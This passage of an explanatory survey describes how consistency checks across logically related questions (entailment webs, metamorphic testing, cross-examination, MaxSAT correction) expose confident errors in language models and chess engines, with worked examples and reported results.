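# Entailment-web consistency checks: using logically related questions to expose confident wrong answers

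## What an entailment web is and how it exposes an error

An entailment-web consistency check looks for a language model's wrong answers without looking up the right ones. The tester asks the model many questions whose true answers must fit together by logic, arithmetic or probability, then looks for answers that cannot all be true. Ordinary grading needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for a forecast about 2028 or a claim nobody has yet managed to check. Without a key, a wrong answer that the model gives confidently and repeats every time looks just like a right one. The hope is that it will contradict something else the model says.

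One statement entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "She died in 1871" entails "she was not alive in 1875". The reverse does not hold, since someone who was not alive in 1875 may have died in another year or not yet been born. A link is any single required relation between answers. Entailment is the best-known kind, and others include contradictions, sums and orderings. An entailment web is a set of questions joined by links, and a consistency check tests whether a model's answers satisfy one or more of those links. A set of answers is coherent if it satisfies every link tested, though it may still fail a link that nobody tested.

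True answers satisfy every link in an entailment web, so if a set of answers breaks a link, at least one of them is false. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a person can verify that some questions are related in a certain way, then their true answers must be related in a corresponding way, even when those answers are unknown. A model whose answers violate that relation is wrong somewhere. A check is sound if it fails only when at least one answer is wrong.

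### Asking again, rewording, and asking something else

Suppose an invented composer was born in 1820 and died in 1881, aged 61. A model asked for the year of her death answers 1871 with high confidence. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer to which the model gives high probability, or for which it states high confidence in words. Such errors are not rare. *HACK* (2025) studied wrong answers to questions on which the model had the right knowledge, and found that between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) measured certainty by the probability of the answer and by semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers all mean the same thing. In one of its settings, about 20% of a Mistral model's errors were above the certainty threshold. Neither figure is a rate for wrong answers in general.

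The test of "1871" that needs the least compute is resampling, which means asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Resampling exposes an answer that varies. If the model gives 1871 every time, the answer is a self-consistent error and resampling doesn't reveal it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that a detector based on agreement between samples does about as badly as guessing on such errors. Their definition is strict, because fifteen fresh samples must all match the model's default answer in meaning. An answer with an 80% chance at each draw would meet that standard only about 4% of the time. A confident error therefore need not be self-consistent in this sense, although the two overlap. The overlap may be growing, since Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that switching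 on a model's reasoning mode makes independently drawn wrong answers coincide more often.

A paraphrase, such as "When did her life end?", asks for the same fact in other words and exposes answers that depend on the phrasing. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) found that models' scores stayed at 94–100% under surface rewording, but GPT-5.4-mini fell to 72.4% when the rewrite was a contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into the equivalent "if not B, then not A". A contrapositive keeps the meaning but requires a step of logic, so it lies somewhere between a paraphrase and a new question.

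An entailment web relies mainly on new questions. The answer to "How old was she when she died?" or "Was she alive in 1875?" is not 1871, so a model cannot pass by repeating that date. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) also distinguish rephrased questions from consequences. They would credit a system with the belief that eagles are birds only if it answered "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" alike and also got the consequences right, such as that eagles lay eggs.

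The terminology in this field is easy to misread. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some studies don't define it at all. "Self-consistency" has at least two meanings. Althoubi uses it for agreement among repeated samples, while Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, note that other researchers use it for freedom from contradiction across different questions. A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still often contradict itself across different questions.

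### The composer's four answers

Suppose the tester asks the model four questions. The table shows the correct answers and two sets of answers the model might give.

| Question | Truth | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was she born? | 1820 | 1820 | 1820 |
| In what year did she die? | 1881 | 1871 | 1871 |
| How old was she at her death? | 61 | 61 | 51 |
| Was she alive in 1875? | Yes | Yes | No |
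| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the first set, a woman born in 1820 who died at 61 must have died in 1881 or 1882, depending on whether her birthday had passed that year, so she cannot have died in 1871. Someone who died in 1871 also cannot have been alive in 1875. This second contradiction is between two answers, but the first involves three. Any two of those three are compatible: birth in 1820 and death in 1871 fit a woman of 50 or 51, death in 1871 at 61 fits a woman born around 1810, and a woman born in 1820 could have died at 61. A check that compared answers two at a time would therefore miss the first contradiction. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove more generally that a set of claims can pass every pairwise comparison and still be impossible as a whole.

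The death year is the only answer involved in both contradictions, and the other three answers are consistent without it. Keeping it would mean rejecting two others, the answer about 1875 and either the birth year or the age. If each answer had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a given single error would be nine times as likely as a given pair of errors, which is a decent reason to suspect the death year.

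These contradictions don't prove that the death year is wrong. If the composer had really died in 1871, at 51, and the model had mixed her up with a longer-lived contemporary when it answered the last two questions, the four answers and their contradictions would be the same, and we would wrongly suspect the death year. The nine-to-one odds assumed that errors are independent, but these two errors would have the same cause.

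In the second set of answers, the model says the person was born in 1820, died in 1871 at age 51, and was not alive in 1875. These answers pass every check, but compared with the true dates, the death year is as wrong as in the first set. This is a coherent error, a wrong answer whose linked answers are wrong in matching ways. The second set contains three wrong answers, while the first contains one. Kassner and colleagues score consistency as one minus the share of applicable links that the answers violate, where a link applies if the model accepts its condition. On the two links used here, the first set scores 0 and the second scores 1.

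A single passage of model output can show the same contrast. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) illustrates a logical inconsistency with a sentence in which Kaiser Wilhelm speaks in 1914 and then, "sixty years later", in 1914 again. Its contrasting example describes the logician Alfred Tarski, born in 1901, as a painter born in 1924, which is false but contradicts nothing else in the sentence. A larger web may still catch this kind of error. If the model that gives 1871 as the year of the composer's death also gives 1878 as the year she conducted a premiere, the two dates conflict and reveal the error, but if it dates the premiere to 1868, the error goes undetected.

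### Kinds of link

The links that testers use are mostly simple, and the composer can supply an example of each.

- Negation: exactly one of "she was alive in 1875" and "she was not alive in 1875" is true.
- Implication: if she died in Paris, she died in France.
- Conjunction: "she wrote operas and symphonies" is true only if she wrote operas and she also wrote symphonies.
- Transitivity: if all her nocturnes are piano pieces, and all her piano pieces are lost, then all her nocturnes are lost.
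- Ordering: she cannot have finished more works by 1860 than by 1870.
- Arithmetic: the year of her death minus the year of her birth equals her age at death, or exceeds it by one.
- Probability: the chance that a lost score of hers turns up by 2030 cannot be higher than the chance that it turns up by 2040.

Models have violated links as simple as these. Cheng and colleagues cite LLaMA-2 70B, which answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether it is not one. They also cite Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but then that a sparrow does not have feet. Both models are now old. Researchers also classify the links differently. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) treats mutual exclusivity, where at most one of several descriptions can apply, as a separate kind of link,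 whereas Kassner and colleagues write it as two implications: if X is a bird it is not a fish, and if X is a fish it is not a bird.

Probability links need a little more machinery, because the answers are numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten of them. Write F(P) for the probability that the model gives to statement P. Then:

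- F(P) + F(not P) = 1;
- if P entails Q, F(P) ≤ F(Q);
- F(P and Q) is no larger than the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and no smaller than F(P) + F(Q) − 1;
- F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

A model that gives 0.8 to one event and 0.7 to another must therefore put the chance of both between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that gives 0.5 to Trump being elected US president and 0.7 to someone else being elected breaks the first rule by a wide margin. Small violations mean less, because the same model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold for failure at a total of about 110% for two outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

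A failed check proves an error only if the link holds without exception. This is why the arithmetic link above includes the phrase "or exceeds it by one". Without it, the check would flag correct answers about everyone who died before their birthday in the year of death. Kassner and colleagues accept looser links, such as "a dog has a tail", and weight each by how strongly they expect it to hold. Fluri and colleagues mainly use links without exceptions and accept that they will find fewer errors as a result.

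### Detecting, locating and correcting

A contradiction in a set of answers can be used to detect an error (establish that some answer is wrong), locate it (find which answer is wrong), or correct it (replace that answer with the right one). Much of the argument over entailment webs comes from confusing these three uses.

The contradictions in the composer example show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The four answers can be right or wrong in sixteen ways, and the two contradictions in the first set rule out only five. The death year is right in three of the remaining eleven, so concluding that it is wrong requires an assumption about how errors arise. Even then, the other answers only narrow the death year to 1881 or 1882, provided the birth year and the age are correct. Yes-or-no answers are easier to correct because an answer located as wrong has just one alternative.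 *BeliefBank* uses yes-or-no questions. It gives the model's answers and the links between them to a solver for weighted MaxSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each statement so that the total weight of violated constraints is smallest. It then flips any answer the solver rejects, such as the belief that a swallow is a fish.

He and colleagues have evidence that the first two tasks are separable in practice as well. They gave models sets of 24 to 32 factual claims with two to six contradictions planted among them, and asked for the largest consistent subset. Of the claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept, 99.7% belonged in the correct subset, but it kept only 61.7% of the claims that it should have. It could tell that something was wrong, but it discarded many sound claims along with the bad ones. When a search procedure used the same model to narrow each conflict down to the smallest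 group of claims that could not all be true, the share of good claims kept rose to 95.7%. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset rather than from a model's answers about its own knowledge, so the experiment tests how well a model can locate a conflict, not whether confident errors produce one.

The main views differ on how much an entailment web can do. Fluri and colleagues hold that detection alone is useful, because a contradiction reveals an error even where no human could supply the correct answer. Kassner and colleagues hold that related answers can also show which answer is wrong, and so improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues claim that forecasters with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, which is a statistical claim about forecasters rather than about single answers. A bolder view is that coherence can be used to elicit the truth, because the set of answers that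 fits together best will tend to be the true one. The objection to all of these views, illustrated by the second set of composer answers, is that a model's wrong answers can be consistent with one another, in which case checking them against one another won't expose the error.

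## The case that a contradiction reveals an error without an answer key

The most modest claim about entailment webs is also the hardest to dispute: when a sound check fails, at least one answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues write the argument with two conditions, P for questions and Q for answers. The tester chooses them so that whenever the questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

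P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

One of their examples is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Here P is the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win, and Q is the rule that the probability of winning can't be higher than the probability of surviving. Verifying P takes some knowledge of how tournaments work but no ability to predict football matches, which makes the argument appealing to anyone who has to supervise a system more capable than they are.

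A 30% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens, so for forecasts, error has to mean distance from the right probability. A contradiction proves that there is such an error and sets a minimum size for it. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite. Whatever the event's right probability p is, the answers should have been p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, but the model's add up to 1.3. The two answers are therefore off by at least 0.3 in total, so at least one of them is off by at least 0.15.

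Contradictions also set a minimum on the number of errors. If a tester asks 100 separate pairs of questions and 30 pairs fail a sound check, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong. The check doesn't set a maximum, because all 200 answers could be wrong even if every pair passed.

### Programs that nobody can mark

Computer scientists had already met this problem in ordinary software. People write programs for hard calculations because they don't know the results, which also makes the results hard to check. One response was the program checker, a second program that verifies the output of the first (Blum and Kannan, 1989, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*). Any output the checker rejects is wrong, but it may also accept wrong outputs (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998, *Metamorphic Testing*). The checker must also run faster than the program it checks, so it can't just solve the problem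 again. Another reason not to compare two programs written for the same task is that both programmers may have made the same mistake (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*).

The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld linearity test, which Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) set out in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, avoids a second program altogether. It compares a program's outputs with one another. Take a program that is supposed to multiply by 3. Correct outputs satisfy f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and the test uses that identity as its link:

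1. Pick two inputs, a and b, at random.
2. Run the program on a, on b and on a + b.
3. Record a failure if the output for a + b differs from the sum of the other two outputs.
4. Repeat with fresh inputs, and reject the program if the share of failures exceeds a threshold.

A correct program returns 12 for 4, 21 for 7 and 33 for 11. If a program returns 12, 21 and 34, the tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without multiplying anything by 3, because 12 and 21 add up to 33. Each round needs three runs, which Moshkovitz (2016) notes in *Linearity Testing* is the minimum for functions of strings of bits. Any pair of outputs on two different non-zero strings fits some linear function, much as any two of the composer's birth year, death year and age at death fit together.

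In the formal version, inputs wrap around like hours on a clock, so a + b is as random as a and b. If the program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, each round fails with probability at most 3ε, because it uses three random inputs. *Linear Consistency Testing* credits Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with the harder converse, that if the identity holds for a large share of pairs, the program is close to some linear function. The algebra therefore makes a pass informative here, but an entailment web of historical dates or forecasts has no comparable theorem.

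Even this theorem guarantees only *some* linear function, which may not be the one the user wants. A program that computes 2x when the user wants 3x returns 8 for 4, 14 for 7 and 22 for 11, and 8 + 14 = 22. It passes every additive check and is wrong on every input except zero. To catch it, the tester needs one value from outside the program, such as the fact that 3 × 1 = 3. Warmbrand describes a "neighbor" test that uses this kind of value. The tester picks a random z and checks that the output for z + 1 exceeds the output for z by 3. The doubling program fails every time. Random inputs are better than a single run on 1, because a mostly correct program might be wrong on 1.

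In Warmbrand's version for multiplication with remainders, a tester who accepts a 1% risk of a wrong verdict needs about 6,900 rounds of the additive check and 192 of the neighbor check. The test then has a 99% chance of passing a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864, and of failing one that is wrong on at least one in 16. It offers no guarantee for programs with error rates between those two.

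The tester for ordinary integer multiplication leaves out the neighbor check, but its additive check still contains an anchor. The inputs wrap round at some limit L but the outputs do not, so whenever a + b passes L, the tester has to allow for an extra 3 × L. The doubling program's outputs differ by only 2 × L in those cases, so it fails.

The same trick would help with the composer. If a model dated everything in her life ten years too late, giving 1830–1891, her age at death and the gap between any two events would still be correct. Checking one date the tester knows for certain would expose the error.

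A tester can also use the additive identity to correct individual outputs. To find 3x, the tester splits x into two random numbers that add up to it, runs the program on both, and adds the outputs. The tester repeats this with new splits and keeps the most common total. If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of inputs, each total is wrong at most two-fifths of the time, so the correct total will be the most common given enough repeats. This method requires replacing a question with random questions of the same kind, which isn't possible for a question like "When did she die?"

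Chen and colleagues extended the approach to programs with less convenient algebra. They called it metamorphic testing, a way to test software without an oracle, which is any means of knowing the correct output. Their best example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every link can be travelled both ways, the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. In their small example, a faulty program returns the route c–d–b–a, with length 34. Running it from a to c exposes the fault. Running it from c to b and from b to a also exposes the fault, because b is on the returned route and the two distances should therefore add up to 34.

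In that last check, the tester knew to ask about b only because the program had put b on the route. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) allows for this by defining a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of several inputs together with their outputs, but Fluri and colleagues define P as a condition on inputs alone. Chen and colleagues wanted to learn from correct outputs as well. One of their faulty programs correctly locates 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. When it is then given 18 and 40, the numbers on either side of 25, it reports that neither is in the list.

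### Chess positions that should score alike

Fluri and colleagues describe their work as a form of metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge. In 2023 few systems outside games were better than people, so the researchers began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). No human can say how a difficult position should score, but even an amateur can see that certain pairs of positions should score alike.

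They used four links of this kind. When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation. Playing the move that Leela recommends should not change it either. Swapping the two sides' pieces and whose turn it is produces the same position with the colours reversed. If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. For this last check, they generated 200,000 boards without pawns, with the same four pieces on each side. The other three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions where the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

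| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Swapping the sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.05, as in the left-hand column, may mean only that both of Leela's scores are slightly off, since they are estimates on a scale two units long. But if the gap is above 0.5, at least one score must be more than 0.25 from the true value, whatever that value is. Gaps that large occurred on about 180 of the rotated or reflected boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. The move allowed White to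 force mate.

More search made these failures rarer but did not eliminate them. With no search, evaluations before and after the recommended move differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. This fell to 0.2% at the default of 400 search steps and to 0.03% at 3,200 steps. Between 400 and 3,200 steps, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to search for boards with large contradictions. It keeps the boards with the largest ones, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. With Leela at 1,600 search steps, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards. The genetic algorithm found them on 0.09%, hence the headline figure of up to nine times more failures, and two reruns gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The advantage exists only for large contradictions. At the 0.05 threshold,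 random sampling found more, 15.0% against about 9%, presumably because the algorithm selects for extreme cases. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence about what a determined tester could find.

They also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, which has a modern neural evaluation and an older one that experts designed by hand. When they gave the older version enough extra search to play as well as Leela, its evaluations contradicted each other less on most measures than those of the neural version at the same playing strength. When both versions had equal search, the older one lost that advantage. They suspect that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. A program can play worse than another but be more consistent, because its mistakes may agree with each other.

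Leela still beats every human despite these contradictions. The checks prove that it makes serious mistakes, but they don't measure how useful it is on average. Whether a few dozen extreme contradictions in 200,000 boards are a reason to distrust it depends on how much harm one blunder would do.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

For language models, Fluri and colleagues turned to forecasts, which nobody can mark until the date arrives. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 four kinds of check:

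- Negation: 175 pairs of opposite questions, whose probabilities should add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: 104 questions in four wordings each, which should all get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: 50 questions about quantities that can move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record, each asked for five years between 2025 and 2040.
- Bayes' rule: 51 sets of four questions about events A and B, whose answers should satisfy Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A).

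The models reasoned in writing before each answer, and the experimenters took the median of three answers to reduce random variation. They scored every violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

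GPT-4's 10.9% failure rate on negation means, by the argument about distance, that at least one forecast was off by more than ten percentage points in about 19 of the 175 pairs. However, many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures came from overlooking the word "not", or from reasoning correctly and then reporting the probability of the opposite event. Those answers were still wrong, but they don't show that the model expected something impossible.

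The figures for Bayes' rule need more caution. Fluri and colleagues conclude from them that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve, because this was the one check on which GPT-4 did little better than its predecessor. But they scored it with the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the 0.2 threshold. If one of the conditional probabilities is 0.8, moving the probability it multiplies from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the product by that much. Both models tended to answer in multiples of 5%, and a coherent forecaster who rounded that way could sometimes exceed the threshold. Fluri and colleagues consider the violations far too large for rounding to matter much, which is convincing for the other three checks but less so for this one.

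A model whose answers vary at random will also contradict itself, so a consistency check might reveal nothing more than asking the same question repeatedly would. Fluri and colleagues tested this by repeating the paraphrase experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, but asking the identical question four times instead of using four wordings. Strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%, so randomness explains only about a fifth of the failures. This control covers only one check and the weaker model, so the result may not hold for other checks or the stronger model.

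They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider the opposite question before answering. Strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes failures from 58.8% to 68.6%. They treat this as slight evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't improve consistency in general. It also suggests that if developers train a model on the same checks that testers use, its good results may not carry over to other logical links between questions.

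Their last application was legal judgment. They took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, made each record worse or better in ten ways, for instance by adding a prior crime or turning a misdemeanour into a felony, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), a suspect would have done better with a worse record. Only ten of these were reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided".

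Here the link between the questions is a norm. Almost everyone would agree that a worse criminal record must not help a suspect, but nobody can prove it. Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues changed the question for their main experiment because an additional crime could conceivably lower the true probability of reoffending, so a violation would not have proved an error.

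The authors name other limits. Some of their paraphrases may have changed the meaning of a question despite manual checking. In strong models, contradictions may become so rare that only a targeted search finds them, and the authors caution that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Forecasts that influence events can also contradict each other without either being a mistake. For example, if publishing a prediction of a bank run would cause one, and publishing a prediction of calm would prevent it, whichever prediction was published would come true.

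The language-model figures come from versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 released in March 2023, so they don't show how often current models contradict themselves. The argument from P and Q doesn't depend on the figures.

### Cross-examination

All of these checks need someone to write the rule in advance. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) adapted courtroom cross-examination to language models in *LM vs LM*. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, questions it, choosing each question after seeing the last answer, and then gives a verdict. The same model can play both roles with different instructions. The entailment web grows during the conversation, as it did when Chen and colleagues chose each test based on the previous output.

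An examination has three stages. The examiner first receives the claim and writes questions to help validate it, which the examinee answers. The examiner then reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Finally, it declares the claim correct or incorrect. In 9–15% of examinations it gave no clear verdict, and the claim was counted as rejected.

In their illustration, the examinee claims that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. Under questioning, it says that beards were not common among Roman emperors and that no known records or paintings show Augustus with one. The examiner rejects the claim. That verdict is sensible, but the answers don't strictly contradict the claim. Augustus could have been the first bearded emperor even if few others had beards, and he could have had a beard that nobody recorded or painted, so a fixed logical rule would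 not have found an error.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 examples from each of four sets of factual questions with known answers: LAMA and PopQA, which turn simple facts into queries; TriviaQA; and Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined claims by the much smaller LLaMA-7B. The researchers used the answer keys only to score the verdicts.

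When ChatGPT examined itself, it rejected between 71% and 77% of its wrong claims, depending on the dataset. Asking "Are you sure?" caught between 18% and 36%. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised the share to 76–84%. For GPT-3, cross-examination could also be compared with rejecting answers to which the model assigned a low probability. On LAMA, rejecting low-probability answers caught 86% of the wrong claims, but only 39% of the rejected claims were wrong. Cross-examination caught 70%, and 79% of the claims it rejected were wrong. These results suggest that cross-examination may help find confident errors, but they aren't direct evidence, because they count all wrong claims together, whether or not the model was confident.

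A sound check would reject no correct claims, but the examiner rejected some. Its precision and the share of wrong claims in each dataset imply that, in single examinations, ChatGPT rejected about 3% of its correct claims on LAMA and 18% on PopQA.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner uses the answers to its questions in reaching its verdict. It might instead rely on its own knowledge. This is a serious concern where ChatGPT examined LLaMA, since ChatGPT answered 81% of the LAMA questions correctly and LLaMA 54%, and a better-informed examiner can reject a false claim without using the answers. A model examining itself has no such advantage, so those results are stronger evidence that the questioning helps expose errors.

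Follow-up questions also help less than they first appear to. The paper describes a large drop in F1 when they are removed, for example from 78 to 68.3 on Natural Questions with GPT-3. (F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified.) But the 78 comes from the majority of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Across the four datasets, the version without follow-ups scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points lower than a single examination with them. Unless the version without follow-ups also had three votes, most of the gain came from voting.

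A second experiment used false claims that the models had been told to invent, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 84–98% of these in single examinations, a higher share than of its own mistakes. This would be expected if a model has correct related knowledge about a falsehood it was told to invent, but often has wrong related knowledge about a mistake it makes unprompted. The researchers' reading of 96 examinations supports this explanation. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly. For example, an examinee that claimed an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) gave the same number when the examiner asked.

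The questions also showed the examinee which claim was being tested, because they came in the same conversation and contained the words "regarding your claim". That makes it easy to fit later answers to the original mistake. Fluri and colleagues put their questions to the model separately, so that a forecast for 2032 could not be adjusted to fit the one for 2028. A cross-examiner could do the same by asking each question in a fresh conversation, but would have to word every question so that it makes sense alone.

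The models in these experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so the detection rates, like the forecasting results, are dated. The trade-off between a fixed rule and an examiner's judgment is more durable. A rule such as "the two probabilities must add up to 1" gives no false alarms if the questions really are opposites, and anyone can verify a failure by hand, but it applies only where someone has found such a relation. An examiner can question any claim, including the many that belong to no obvious sum or ordering, but its verdict comes from a fallible model. Fluri and colleagues suggest having people or trustworthy models review whatever the looser checks flag.

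One could also combine the two by having an examiner choose the questions and a fixed rule judge the answers. In the composer's case, the examiner might ask for her birth year and her age at death, and arithmetic would decide whether they fit a death in 1871. The examiner's mistakes would then only waste questions, and a failed check would still prove that one of the answers was wrong. This wouldn't have worked for the claim about Augustus's beard, because the evidence against it was only suggestive.

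## The case that related answers can show which one is wrong

A failed check proves that some answer is wrong, but not which one. Kassner and colleagues hold that the model's other answers can often identify it. A wrong answer tends to clash with more of them, or with ones the model is surer of, than the right answer would. Rejecting the wrong answer is then the smallest change that makes the set coherent. The composer's death year was suspect because rejecting it removed both contradictions, while keeping it meant rejecting two other answers.

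A person can weigh four answers in their head, but there are about 10³⁰ ways to accept or overrule 100 yes-or-no answers, so researchers use a weighted MaxSAT solver.

### Weighted MaxSAT by hand

A MaxSAT solver takes a list of clauses, each of which joins statements or their negations with "or" and is true if at least one part is true. The link "if a peahen is a female bird, she lays eggs" becomes "a peahen is not a female bird, or she lays eggs". Every clause has a weight, and the solver looks for the assignment of true and false that violates the least total weight. Some links should never be violated, and *Learning to Solve Weighted Maximum Satisfiability with a Co-Training Architecture* (2025) notes that a large enough weight makes a clause hard in this sense, because violating it would add more weight than could be avoided elsewhere.

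Each of the model's answers is also a clause, with a single part, and its weight is the penalty for overruling it. A natural choice of weight is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to its answer. The weight is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 2.20 at 0.90 and 4.60 at 0.99. Adding log-odds corresponds to multiplying the odds of independent answers. With the composer's answers at 0.90 each, overruling two instead of one adds 2.20 to the penalty, which is the natural logarithm of the nine-to-one odds against the death year.

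Now suppose a model gives these two answers about peahens, the first of them wrong:

- Does a peahen lay eggs? No, at 0.97 (weight 3.48).
- Is a peahen a female bird? Yes, at 0.95 (weight 2.94).

If the link between them is hard, the solver has these options:

| Female bird? | Lays eggs? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Breaks the hard link |
| Yes | Yes | 3.48 |
| No | No | 2.94 |
| No | Yes | 6.42 |

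The consistent option with the lowest penalty is that a peahen is not a female bird. The solver removes the contradiction by rejecting the correct answer, so the set now contains two errors instead of one.

The model answers yes at 0.95 to a third question, "Does a peahen sit on eggs that she has laid?" This answer also entails that she lays eggs. To keep the denial, the solver would now have to reject both supporting answers, whose weights total 5.89 (2.944 each before rounding). The denial's weight is still 3.48, so the solver reverses it, which makes all three answers right. If the model's errors are independent, this outcome is about eleven times as probable as the alternative.

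The number of supporting answers needed to overturn an error depends on the confidence of both the error and the supporting answers. Two supporting answers at 0.95 confidence overturn an error at 0.97, but an error at 0.999 takes three and an error at 0.9999 takes four. If the supporting answers are at only 0.70, it takes five to overturn the error at 0.97.

These sums assume that each supporting answer adds new evidence. If the third question had been "Is a peahen a bird of the female sex?", the solver would still have counted 5.89. But a model that is wrong about one wording is probably wrong about the other, so the real evidence would have been barely above 2.94. The sums also need confidence scores that track accuracy. If a model gives every answer 0.97, the solver can only count answers. If it gives its errors 0.9999 and its correct answers 0.90, the weights favor keeping the errors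 over the correct answers.

### Four systems and their results

Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank in 2021 to correct a model's answers in this way. Three related systems followed. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) takes the links from a model's own explanations. ConCoRD (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*) compares answers using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In REFLEX (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models with Rationality*), the model generates the links and then evaluates them.

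The table gives their results as percentages. Consistency is the share of applicable links that the answers satisfy. For BeliefBank and ConCoRD, accuracy means F1, which combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

| System | Model and test | Accuracy before → after | Consistency before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Macaw-Large, animals and plants | 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5 → 96.0 |
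| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3, Com2Sense | 58.1 → 72.5 | – |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3, CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 → 69.5 | – |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3, CREAK | 60.3 → 85.2 | – |
| ConCoRD | Macaw-Large, BeliefBank data | 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| ConCoRD | Macaw-3B, BeliefBank data | 85.5 → 93.1 | 87.1 → 94.7 |
| REFLEX | Entailer, EntailmentBank | 79.4 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 96.1 |
| REFLEX | Entailer, OBQA | 74.0 → 75.0 | 88.2 → 95.9 |
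| REFLEX | Entailer, QuaRTz | 80.2 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 96.6 |

All of these models are now several generations old, and their baseline scores reflect that. GPT-3 did barely better than chance on two of its three sets of true-or-false questions.

### Links that people write

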